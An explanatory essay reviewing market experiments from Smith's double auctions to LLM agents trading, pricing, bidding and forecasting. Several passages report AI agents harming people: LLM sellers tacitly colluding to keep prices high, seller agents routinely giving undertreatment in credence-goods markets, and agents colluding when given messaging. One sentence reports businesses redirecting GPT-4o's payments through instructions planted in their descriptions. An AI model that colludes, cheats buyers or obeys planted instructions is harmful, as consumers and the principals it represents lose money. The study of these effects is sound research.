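In a double auction, buyers call out what they would pay and sellers what they would accept. The highest offer to buy is the standing bid, the lowest offer to sell is the standing ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trade happens when someone accepts the other side's price. Most large stock exchanges work this way.

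In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) reported ten such markets run with groups of people. In the first, 11 buyers each held a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and 11 sellers each held a card showing the least they could accept. The amounts on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and nobody saw anyone else's card.

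At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so $2.00 is the equilibrium price. The units are worth $15.75 in total to those six buyers and cost the six sellers $8.25, so the largest possible gain from trade is $7.50. The sixth trade, between the $2.00 buyer and the $2.00 seller, adds nothing, so five trades can also capture the full gain. More trades do not always produce more gain. Smith pointed out that all 11 pairs could trade with no gain at all if each buyer happened to deal with the seller whose cost equalled the buyer's value.

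Smith's traders shouted bids and offers over five trading periods, with the same cards each time. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first period to $2.03 in the last. Prices typically differed from the $2.00 equilibrium price by about 24 cents in the first period and 7 cents in the last (standard deviations around equilibrium of 11.8% and 3.5% of that price).

Smith's counts of who traded also show how good the allocation was. In the last period, the right six buyers and six sellers traded, which yielded the full possible gain of $7.50. The fourth period had seven trades, including one buyer and one seller who should have stayed out. Because all prices in this market lay between $1.70 and $2.25, these two must have been the $1.75 buyer and the $2.25 seller. Their participation reduced the total gain by 50 cents, to 93% of the maximum.

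Prices moved strongly towards the equilibrium in eight of the ten markets, which had different patterns of supply and demand. In one of them, price dispersion fell from 49.1 to 3.4 by the fourth period.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much a market's efficiency depends on its traders trying to do well. They replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, learned nothing and did not seek profit. As long as the rules prevented the programs from trading at a loss, the markets captured close to 100% of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' intelligence.

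Smith's cards help to explain this result. Suppose the standing ask is $2.00 and each buyer names a random price between zero and the limit on their card. The $3.25 buyer names at least $2.00 about 38% of the time, the $2.25 buyer 11% of the time, and the $1.75 buyer never. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to get it, although nobody is aiming for that. Random traders do less well at finding the equilibrium price. Their prices were more scattered than people's, and Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average price can miss the equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images.

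### Language models in the same market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reran Smith's first market with LLM agents. The results were worse than with people, which is surprising given how well random programs allocate goods.

The experiment tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 agents in a market ran on the same model, and each model played ten runs of five rounds. On each turn, the program randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded in that round and asked whether it would post a price. A bid at or above the standing ask traded immediately at the ask. A bid between the standing bid and the standing ask became the new standing bid, and a lower one had no effect. The rules for sellers mirrored these. Each agent saw its own limit, the standing prices and the history of the market, and had instructions to maximise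 its profit. A round lasted at most 300 turns.

The table shows price dispersion and then, for the models, the share of possible gains that the market captured. The models' figures are averages over ten runs.

| Round | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People (Smith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1, 47% | 27.6, 79% | 24.7, 83% | 11.8 |
| 2 | 22.1, 59% | 18.2, 86% | 20.6, 70% | 8.1 |
| 3 | 18.6, 56% | 12.6, 89% | 25.7, 66% | 5.2 |
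| 4 | 18.8, 36% | 13.6, 89% | 20.9, 58% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 15.6, 67% | 11.7, 91% | 28.1, 72% | 3.5 |

No model reached the equilibrium, and only GPT-5.4 mini came steadily closer to it. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, and it made 5.5 to 6.2 trades per round. GPT-5.4 made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, too few to capture the full gain.

The main obstacle was that agents moved prices in small steps, usually improving on the standing price by a single cent. A one-cent improvement gives an agent the best offer on its side at almost no loss of profit, but it closes the spread very slowly. With 22 agents and 300 turns, each agent gets about 14 turns if nobody trades. Closing a $1.50 spread one cent at a time takes 150 turns, which is half the round. GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused to accept the other side's price until the spread was close to zero, so rounds ended while agents that could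 have traded at a profit were still haggling. Gode and Sunder's random traders avoid this problem because they often name a price well beyond what the other side is asking.

GPT-5.4 mini probably did best because its buyers were less careful with their profit. Nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, whereas over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps. The buyers' large concessions got trades done, which fits with average prices above $2.00. Struski and colleagues call the smaller model's lead surprising and warn that they did not design the study to test the effect of model size.

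However, readiness to close deals cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini agents accepted the other side's price at an average spread of about 50 cents, sooner than either GPT model, yet their prices stayed scattered and their markets captured less of the gains from trade in the last round than in the first. This may be because, when agents trade across a wide spread, the price depends heavily on which side happens to give way.

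The comparison with people is also uneven. Five rounds were enough for Smith's traders, but Smith called for final bids once or twice before closing the market. The agents' prompt mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, although they could have inferred it from the numbered history after the first round. An agent that does not expect a round to end has little reason to give up profit for a quick deal. The human column comes from a single session, and the models all traded under one prompt with one symmetrical set of cards.

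Tests on three models, two of them from the same company, show that a double auction does not guarantee efficient trade among LLM agents told to maximise profit. Such markets might still work with a clear deadline, more rounds or a different prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini was still improving when the runs ended. Struski and colleagues also argue that if agents can trade above the competitive price without colluding, a high price alone does not prove collusion.

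### Agents that trade for people

Smith's traders had their price limits printed on a card, and all traded the same good. An agent that shops for a person first has to find out what the person wants, who sells it and on what terms. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some LLM agents shopped for customers, and others represented businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase was worth nothing unless it included all of them. The shopping agents could search a directory but had to ask the businesses about details.

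Customer welfare here is the value of all purchases that met the customers' needs, minus the prices paid. When the program gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Welfare was lower when agents had to search for themselves, but the proprietary models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking its other features.

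Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases as a result. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers then sometimes arrived first.

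The order of arrival mattered because agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. The paper's abstract puts the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case it was 4.5 times, with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the later ones are no better. If they are better, the bias weakens the role of prices in Hayek's account, because a restaurant that cuts its prices but replies a few seconds late may gain no customers, which gives its owner more reason to invest in faster software than in better food.

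Some agents were also easy to mislead. A business could often redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to itself by planting fake instructions in its description, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick in the test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual scores are already somewhat old. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so bad purchases had no real consequences.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, by contrast, the agents traded employees' real belongings. The market ran in four parallel versions, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know about this difference while the agents were trading.

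The stronger model, Opus, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers whose agents had this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand.

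Most of this advantage is a transfer from one employee to another. The extra $27 for the bike went from its buyer to its seller, and the same person got the bike at either price. Only the additional deals could have increased the total gain, and Anthropic did not measure how much the participants valued what they received. Project Deal is therefore better evidence about who profits from a market of agents than about how well such a market allocates goods.

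Participants seemed not to notice when they had the weaker agent, Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus market and 11 preferred those of their Haiku market. That split is consistent with either no preference or a fairly strong one, so people may have noticed a difference. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues, which is a friendlier setting than most markets.

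One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste well but didn't know he owned one, which he could have told it at once. The agents had only an interview of less than ten minutes to go on. Hayek worried that knowledge would be lost on its way to a central board, but it can also be lost between a person and their own agent.

### When the seller knows more than the buyer

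People who take a car to a mechanic often cannot tell whether they needed the repair, even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for credence goods with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers can tell which. A major treatment costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem. A minor treatment costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers first post a price for each treatment. If no rule stops them, they can provide the minor treatment to someone with a big problem, or charge the major price for a minor treatment.

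In a single round without rules, the market collapsed because no buyer approached a seller, unless the sellers' prompt told them to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller. Sellers given that prompt set prices so low that they lost money. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, all the buyers took part.

A weaker rule only required sellers to charge for the treatment they had provided. Sellers without a stated goal then charged on average 4 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. Their profit was 2 on the minor treatment and 1 on the major one, so they earned more by always providing the minor treatment. A buyer who works this out expects an average benefit of 5 for a price of 4, a gain of 1, and should not buy, but all the buyers did. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9. They earned 3 from either treatment, so they gained nothing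 by cheating. With honest treatment, a buyer could expect to gain 3, which is 10 minus the average price of 7, but none bought.

No consistent view of the sellers explains both choices, since a buyer who trusted all of them would have bought in both cases and one who trusted none would have stayed out of both. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at how high the prices were rather than at which treatment the prices rewarded. As in Hayek's account, the prices contained information the buyers needed, but the buyers did not use it.

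When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers entered the market, but cheating persisted. Sellers without a stated goal gave the minor treatment for nearly every big problem, while people in an earlier experiment with almost the same set-up did so for 73% of them. The agents' market still captured 47% of the possible gains, against 13% for the people. The rule that sellers must charge for the treatment they actually gave raised the people's share to 34% and lowered the agents' share to 9%. These results come from one model and one set of prompts, so the rule might not harm every agent market, but a designer cannot assume that a rule which helps people will also help their agents.

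### Auctions among models

AI models can also sell their own work. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which models bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. A prompt's value to a model is the model's expected reward minus its cost of answering.

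A model that bids its full value makes no profit, so it bids less, and a prompt can then go to a model that values it less. Suppose that a prompt is worth 10 to model A and 8 to model B. If A bids 6 and B bids 7, B wins and the market loses 2 of the possible 10. The price of anarchy measures how large such losses can be. For auctions, it is usually expressed as the share of the best possible value that remains in the worst equilibrium.

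Earlier theorems guarantee that this share is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, if the bidders' values are independent of one another. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee improves when several models are good at the same prompts. Suppose that at least two bidders always value the prompt at no less than a share f of the average best value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and therefore the winner's value, at or above that floor. Of the remaining share, 1 − f, the auction still captures at least 63%. The total is

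f + (1 − f)(1 − 1/e)

which is about 82% when f is one half. If the competition sometimes fails, more competitors are needed. When bidders reach 90% of the average best value on only 90% of prompts, two of them do not improve on 63%, but four raise the guarantee to about 74% and sixteen to about 84%. The second new result is that the 86.5% guarantee holds approximately when values are nearly independent among prompts of the same kind.

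In a simulation with 110 models and over 30,000 prompts, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, well above the 79.9% that the new bound guaranteed for this market. Weak competition led to noticeable losses in smaller groups. When one strong general model bid against three weak or specialised ones, the loss was 5.1%. Replacing one of the three with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%. A platform can create such competition by entering its own model.

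A central router that sent each of 20 kinds of prompt to the model with the best average on that kind achieved 89.4%, about ten points less than the auction. The router had only averages, while each bidder could act on what it knew about the particular prompt, so the gap measures how much local knowledge is worth when the centre lacks it. This is only limited support for Hayek, because it doesn't show whether the centre has to lack that knowledge. The researchers estimated all the bidders' values from one shared dataset, and a router with access to those estimates would have picked the best model every time.

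The simulation also assumed that bidders are good at bidding. An algorithm, not a language model, calculated the bids by repeatedly adjusting each bidder's strategy to those of the others. The guarantees apply only to bidders that have reached an equilibrium, and the LLM traders in Smith's market did not reach one in five rounds.

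## When pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement

Competition lowers prices because a seller who charges a little less than its rivals takes some of their customers. If all the sellers hold back from doing this, they have coordinated well and earn more, but their customers pay higher prices.

Tacit collusion means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The competitive level is the equilibrium price of a market that opens only once, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. Sellers in a cartel keep prices high by agreement, and under antitrust law high prices are generally an offence only if there is such an agreement.

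Prices can also rise together without collusion. If crude oil becomes more expensive, every petrol station in town may raise its price on the same day without earning a larger margin. Sellers may also charge too much because they haven't discovered that a lower price would earn them more. Buyers still overpay in that case, but the price should fall once a seller tries a cut and profits from it. A collusive price lasts because each seller expects the others to retaliate against a cut.

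### Why a seller might not cut its price

Most experiments on pricing agents use the same simulated market, in which each unit costs 1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and each seller earns 22.3 per round. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92, and each seller would earn 33.8. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 41.2 in that round and the second about 20. No other price would earn the first seller more while the second charges 1.92.

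In a single round, the cut pays. If the sellers meet every round and both follow the rule "charge 1.92 until somebody undercuts, then charge 1.47 forever", a cut still brings 7.4 extra in the first round, but it costs 11.5 in every later round.

Whether the cut pays depends on the seller's patience. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth to the seller now. The later losses are then worth 11.5 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ). The seller does better to keep its price high if

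7.4 ≤ 11.5 × δ/(1 − δ)

or δ ≥ 7.4/18.9, about 0.39. In general, if a seller earns C at the high price, D in the round when it undercuts and N at the competitive price, high prices can last when δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). The threat is believable because 1.47 is itself an equilibrium price, so neither seller gains by abandoning the punishment alone. Even a punishment lasting one round would be enough if δ is at least 0.64.

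These thresholds are low. A firm that changes its prices daily and discounts profits by 10% a year has a daily δ above 0.999. More sellers make collusion harder, since each has more customers to win by undercutting. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a four-seller version of the market, in which a seller that undercuts the other three raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Profit in the competitive equilibrium is 0.08. The formula then gives a minimum δ of 0.54, which is still easy to meet.

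The formula shows only that high prices can last. Charging 1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are, and sellers that cannot talk need some other way to reach the higher price.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can keep prices high without an agreement. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how much each price will earn in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and adjusts the estimate after seeing the result. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return gradually to the high price, which is better evidence of collusion than the price level alone.

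Later work disputed what these results mean. According to Lee's review, two research groups showed that high prices can also appear when the programs explore too little, and another found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from what it would have earned at other prices. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, and competitors can exploit it, so it was unclear whether firms would use it.

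### Language models as sellers

An LLM needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompts did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

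The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second stated that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above 1.47 with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92. Agents given the first prompt answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the second prompt seems to have shifted the agents' attention without giving them new information.

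A third prompt added that profit now is better than profit later, which should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69. However, the prompt did not specify how much better, and a mild preference for early profits should make no difference with a threshold of 0.39.

The result does not depend on GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. Each seller earned 27.2 per round, a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly profit.

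To test whether plans to avoid price wars helped keep prices high, the researchers reset earlier runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set a price again. The price was 0.04 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The plans therefore affect prices, but the effect is small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

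There is less evidence that a competitor would have punished a price cut. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 that its competitor had cut in the previous round. At that rate, an agent would respond to a cut from 1.92 to 1.66 by lowering its own price by less than 0.03, which would cost the undercutting seller far less than the 7.4 it had gained. The estimate averages over many small price changes, so agents might react more strongly to a large cut. But it suggests that the agents kept prices high more because they expected a price war than because their competitor would have started a serious one.

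Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that low bids save money, and 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win.

### Traders who hold back

In financial markets, traders with better information can collude by trading on it less. A trader who learns that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy, but large purchases push the price up and reveal the information. Several such traders earn more in total if they all buy modestly, although each would gain by buying more while the others still buy modestly.

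Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading by Q-learning programs. The programs earned more than they would in competition, in two ways. The first resembles the threat of a price war. The programs cannot see one another's orders, but if the price moves only moderately after news, the others have probably held back too. If it moves sharply, all the programs trade aggressively for a while. This works only when prices show clearly enough what the others did, which requires little random trading and many investors who respond to prices rather than news.

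In noisier markets, the programs avoided large trades because of a learning error. Suppose a program tries a large purchase just as random orders push the price up. The trade does badly, so the program lowers its estimate of how profitable large trades are and mostly stops making them, which leaves the estimate uncorrected. A program that was lucky keeps making large trades, and later results correct its estimate. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Dou and colleagues call the result collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both kinds of market, other traders lose out and prices reflect less of what the informed traders know.

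Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement and intent. For the first mechanism, this is mainly a dispute about the word "collusion", since economists have long studied collusion by threat without agreement. The objection is stronger against the second, where the programs have failed to learn that aggressive trading is profitable. Dou and colleagues count this behaviour as collusion because each program could gain in the short run by trading more, at the others' expense.

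Later research by Dou and Goldstein considers traders who act too aggressively together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models a market with a few informed speculators and many trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. If the speculators all buy at once, the price rises and the trend-followers start buying too. The speculators can then sell to them for more than the asset is worth. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors. The concern is AI systems that plan ahead, because the speculators must accept a worse price now to profit later. Each would also be tempted to sell before the others, so the scheme needs some of the same restraint as keeping prices high in a shop. The result is theoretical and isn't evidence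 that trading firms already do this.

### When high prices are not collusion

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since LLM traders in double auctions also failed to reach the competitive price. Struski and colleagues add that one-cent price cuts, which other researchers have read as a sign of collusion, may occur just because agents base their offers on the prices they see.

The doubt about high prices is weaker for GPT-4 in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Before the main runs, they tested it as the only seller in a market, and it found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three tests. So it could learn what a price earns, although learning how a competitor will respond is harder.

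Lee's experiment with four sellers shows that high prices can have very different causes. It used small, cheap models from four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano), with reasoning set to the minimum. Each combination of sellers played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, a profit share of 0% means the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit.

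| Sellers | Average price | Profit share | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers charged the most and earned less than they would have in competition, because their prices drove buyers away. This hurts sellers and buyers alike, so it cannot be successful collusion. Agents' descriptions of their market are poor evidence of whether they are colluding successfully. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.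 Some DeepSeek agents described prices close to the competitive level as tacit collusion.

Even the profitable markets do not clearly show collusion sustained by the threat of a price war. After round 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. Many of these undercuts were probably too small to matter much. Still, sellers that rarely respond do little to deter undercutting. Lee calls the outcome collusion because of the profits, but some of it looks more like sellers that reached a high price and stopped trying others.

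Undercutting paid in markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers. The DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and had a profit share of 87%, while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and had a profit share of 59%. Gemini kept the market's price up but earned less than DeepSeek, which followed just below it. An authority that looked for the seller with the largest gain might find one that had never raised its price.

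Using different models did not reliably prevent high prices. Markets with one seller of each model came close to the competitive price, but those with two Gemini and two Claude sellers were the most profitable. Across all combinations, mixed markets did not differ significantly from markets with a single model. The effects of particular pairings are uncertain because none remains significant after correction for the number of tests.

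Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an experiment in which two LLM-run firms could each make two products. Without exchanging messages, each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. This division of work may lower costs, but it leaves buyers of each product with less choice. Lee reports that in the newer experiment, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Lee also reports that forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

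### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), examined German petrol stations. As Lee summarises it, where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Shared fuel costs would not explain larger margins, and if the software simply helped a station set better prices, adoption by one station should have had some effect. This suggests that the programs' responses to each other mattered. However, the stations chose when to adopt the software, so something else about those markets may have contributed.

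Research on Amazon found pricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. But Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that prices can rise for all sellers just because one can change its prices faster than the others. A slower seller gains little from cutting its price if a competitor can immediately undercut it. Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that firms using AI for pricing increased their markups faster, though this might partly reflect which firms chose to adopt it.

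These studies concern pricing software in general, and none isolates the effect of LLM agents. Some firms, including Delta and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI for pricing, so field evidence may follow.

Simulated markets leave out things that could make collusion harder, above all new competitors attracted by high profits. They also leave out things that could make it easier, such as sellers buying their software from the same supplier or agents sending each other messages. Fish and colleagues report that when the company Andon Labs gave LLM agents ways to communicate, the agents used them to collude. In Fish and colleagues' own simulations, high prices persisted when demand varied randomly or one seller's product was better than the other's. The simulations therefore give good reason to monitor markets where a few sellers use AI to set prices, but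 they cannot predict how much prices would rise.

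## How markets pool scattered information

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability that the event will happen. Researchers can later compare this forecast with the outcome, so they can test whether trading combines what different people know more easily than they could in an ordinary market.

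Reading the price as a probability is a simplification. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the debate over this reading. Under one assumption about how traders treat risk, the price equals their average belief, weighted by how much money each has. Under another, the price gives only a range that must contain the average belief. Prediction markets still have a good record in practice. Over five US presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the result than the polls did in 74% of 964 comparisons, and their election-eve forecasts missed by an average of 1.33 percentage points.

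### How a trade reveals a signal

Suppose a company will meet its profit target if sales were good in at least two of three countries. Three traders each know the sales figure for a different country, and good and bad figures are equally likely. All three figures are good, but no trader knows that.

The first trader has a good figure, so the company will miss its target only if sales were bad in both of the other countries. The chance of success is 3/4, and the trader buys until the price reaches 0.75. The second trader can infer from this price that the first figure is good, because a trader with a bad figure would have put the chance at 1/4 and moved the price to 0.25. The second trader's own figure is also good, so the company will hit its target, and the price rises to almost 1. The third trader now knows from the price that the company will hit its target, without having seen either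 of the other figures.

This is the easiest of the four cases that *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests in an experiment with LLM agents. The inference works only if the first trader moves the price all the way to their own belief and the second trader knows how the first would have acted on a different signal. If people sometimes buy on impulse, a price of 0.75 is weaker evidence.

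### Hanson's market scoring rule

A market with three traders may have nobody willing to take the other side of a trade. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with an automated market maker. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes it as a combination of a betting market and a scoring rule, a formula that pays a single forecaster according to how accurate their probability turns out to be.

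The market maker sells Yes shares, which pay 1 if the event happens, and No shares, which pay 1 if it does not. If it has sold y Yes shares and n No shares so far, the price of Yes is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where b is a number that the operator chooses. The price starts at 0.50 if y and n are equal. A trader who raises the price from p to r pays b × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)] in total.

With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 takes 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. They cost 100 × ln 1.25, or about 22.3, an average of 55 cents each. The trader gains 18.2 if the event happens and loses 22.3 if it does not, so someone who believes the probability is 60% expects to gain about 2.0. Beyond 0.60, each further share costs more than this trader thinks it is worth, and buying all the way to 0.70 would turn the expected gain into a loss of about 0.2. A trader who cares only about the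 current trade, and not about risk, therefore does best to stop when the price matches their own belief. The others need the price to match that belief in order to infer the trader's signal.

When the price starts at 0.50, the operator can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. It loses this much if traders push the correct outcome's price all the way to 1, no matter how many of them trade or how often the price changes direction. This loss is what the operator pays for the forecast. A smaller b reduces it but also makes the price easier to distort. With b = 10, the operator can lose at most 6.9, but anyone can move the price from 0.50 to 0.60 for 2.2.

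### Ostrovsky's theorem

A trader who expects to trade again may prefer to hide a signal. The first trader in the example could sell despite the good figure to mislead the others, then buy more cheaply later. Ostrovsky (2012) proved that, for a broad class of securities, the price in every equilibrium still converges to what the security is worth given everything the traders know between them as the end of trading approaches.

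The proof needs a shared prior, meaning that all the traders assign the same probabilities to the same possible states of the world before they receive their signals. Ostrovsky, in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the traders' signals together identify the true one, and that the traders are risk-neutral, so they value a certain gain of 1 as much as an even chance of winning 2. Because the traders are in equilibrium, each interprets the others' trades correctly, which can require reasoning about what the others have inferred from earlier trades.

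The last premise is that the security is separable. A contract that pays $1 if two fair coins match is not separable. Suppose two people each toss one of the coins and see only their own result. Whatever they see, both put the chance of a match at one half. At a price of $0.50 neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays there, although together they know whether the coins match.

A contract that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. Someone who sees tails knows it is worthless and sells, while someone who sees heads values it at 0.50. In general, a security is separable if no shared prior allows the price to get stuck at a wrong value that equals every trader's estimate whatever signals they receive, as happens with the matching coins. If its price settled at an uninformative value, some trader could profit from their signal, so that price would not be an equilibrium. Contracts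 that pay in exactly one state are always separable.

These assumptions are demanding. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable, so they let traders acquire further signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) weakened the assumption about beliefs by modelling traders who have only imprecise probabilities and dislike that uncertainty. With such traders, even markets for separable securities can fail to pool information, and the starting price can affect the result. An experiment with prediction markets supported both predictions.

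### Paying for information

In Ostrovsky's theorem, traders have their signals from the start and pay nothing for them. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that when information is costly, prices can reveal only part of what informed traders know, because those traders need some profit to cover their costs. If prices revealed everything, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would have nothing to reveal.

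Hanson's formula shows how this limits accuracy. Suppose a trader can pay to find out for certain whether the event will happen. With b = 100 and a price of 0.50, this knowledge is worth 69.3. At a price of 0.95, if such events do happen 95% of the time, it is worth only 19.9 on average. If finding out costs 20, nobody will check, even though one such event in twenty does not happen. The operator can make checking worthwhile by raising b, but this increases the operator's possible loss.

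Waiting also costs traders money. Someone who buys a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60 expects to gain 10 cents whether the answer comes tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the money could have earned more elsewhere. In Maresca's simulations with LLM traders, moving the event from four days to two years away cut the share of wealth they put into the market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest on their positions raised it to 62%. The delay had little effect on the price, which had a bias of 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 in theory. However, the simulated traders got the same information for free in both cases, so the result does not show that people would still research a distant event.

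Field evidence supports the idea that accuracy depends on a few informed traders. Galanis reports that Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) studied real prediction markets that used Hanson's rule and found that informed traders were a small minority, that only they earned the profits expected from informed trading, and that markets with such traders forecast better.

### Laboratory markets with people

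In laboratory markets, researchers know which signals they gave traders, so they can check how much of that information reaches the price. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran some of the earliest such experiments. In 1982 they showed that a market can spread what insiders know to uninformed traders. Their 1988 study tested a harder case, in which no trader knows the answer but their combined information reveals it. Prices pooled the information in some of these markets but not others. The successes included markets where people could trade a separate contract for each possible state. This fits Ostrovsky's later theorem, since such contracts are always separable.

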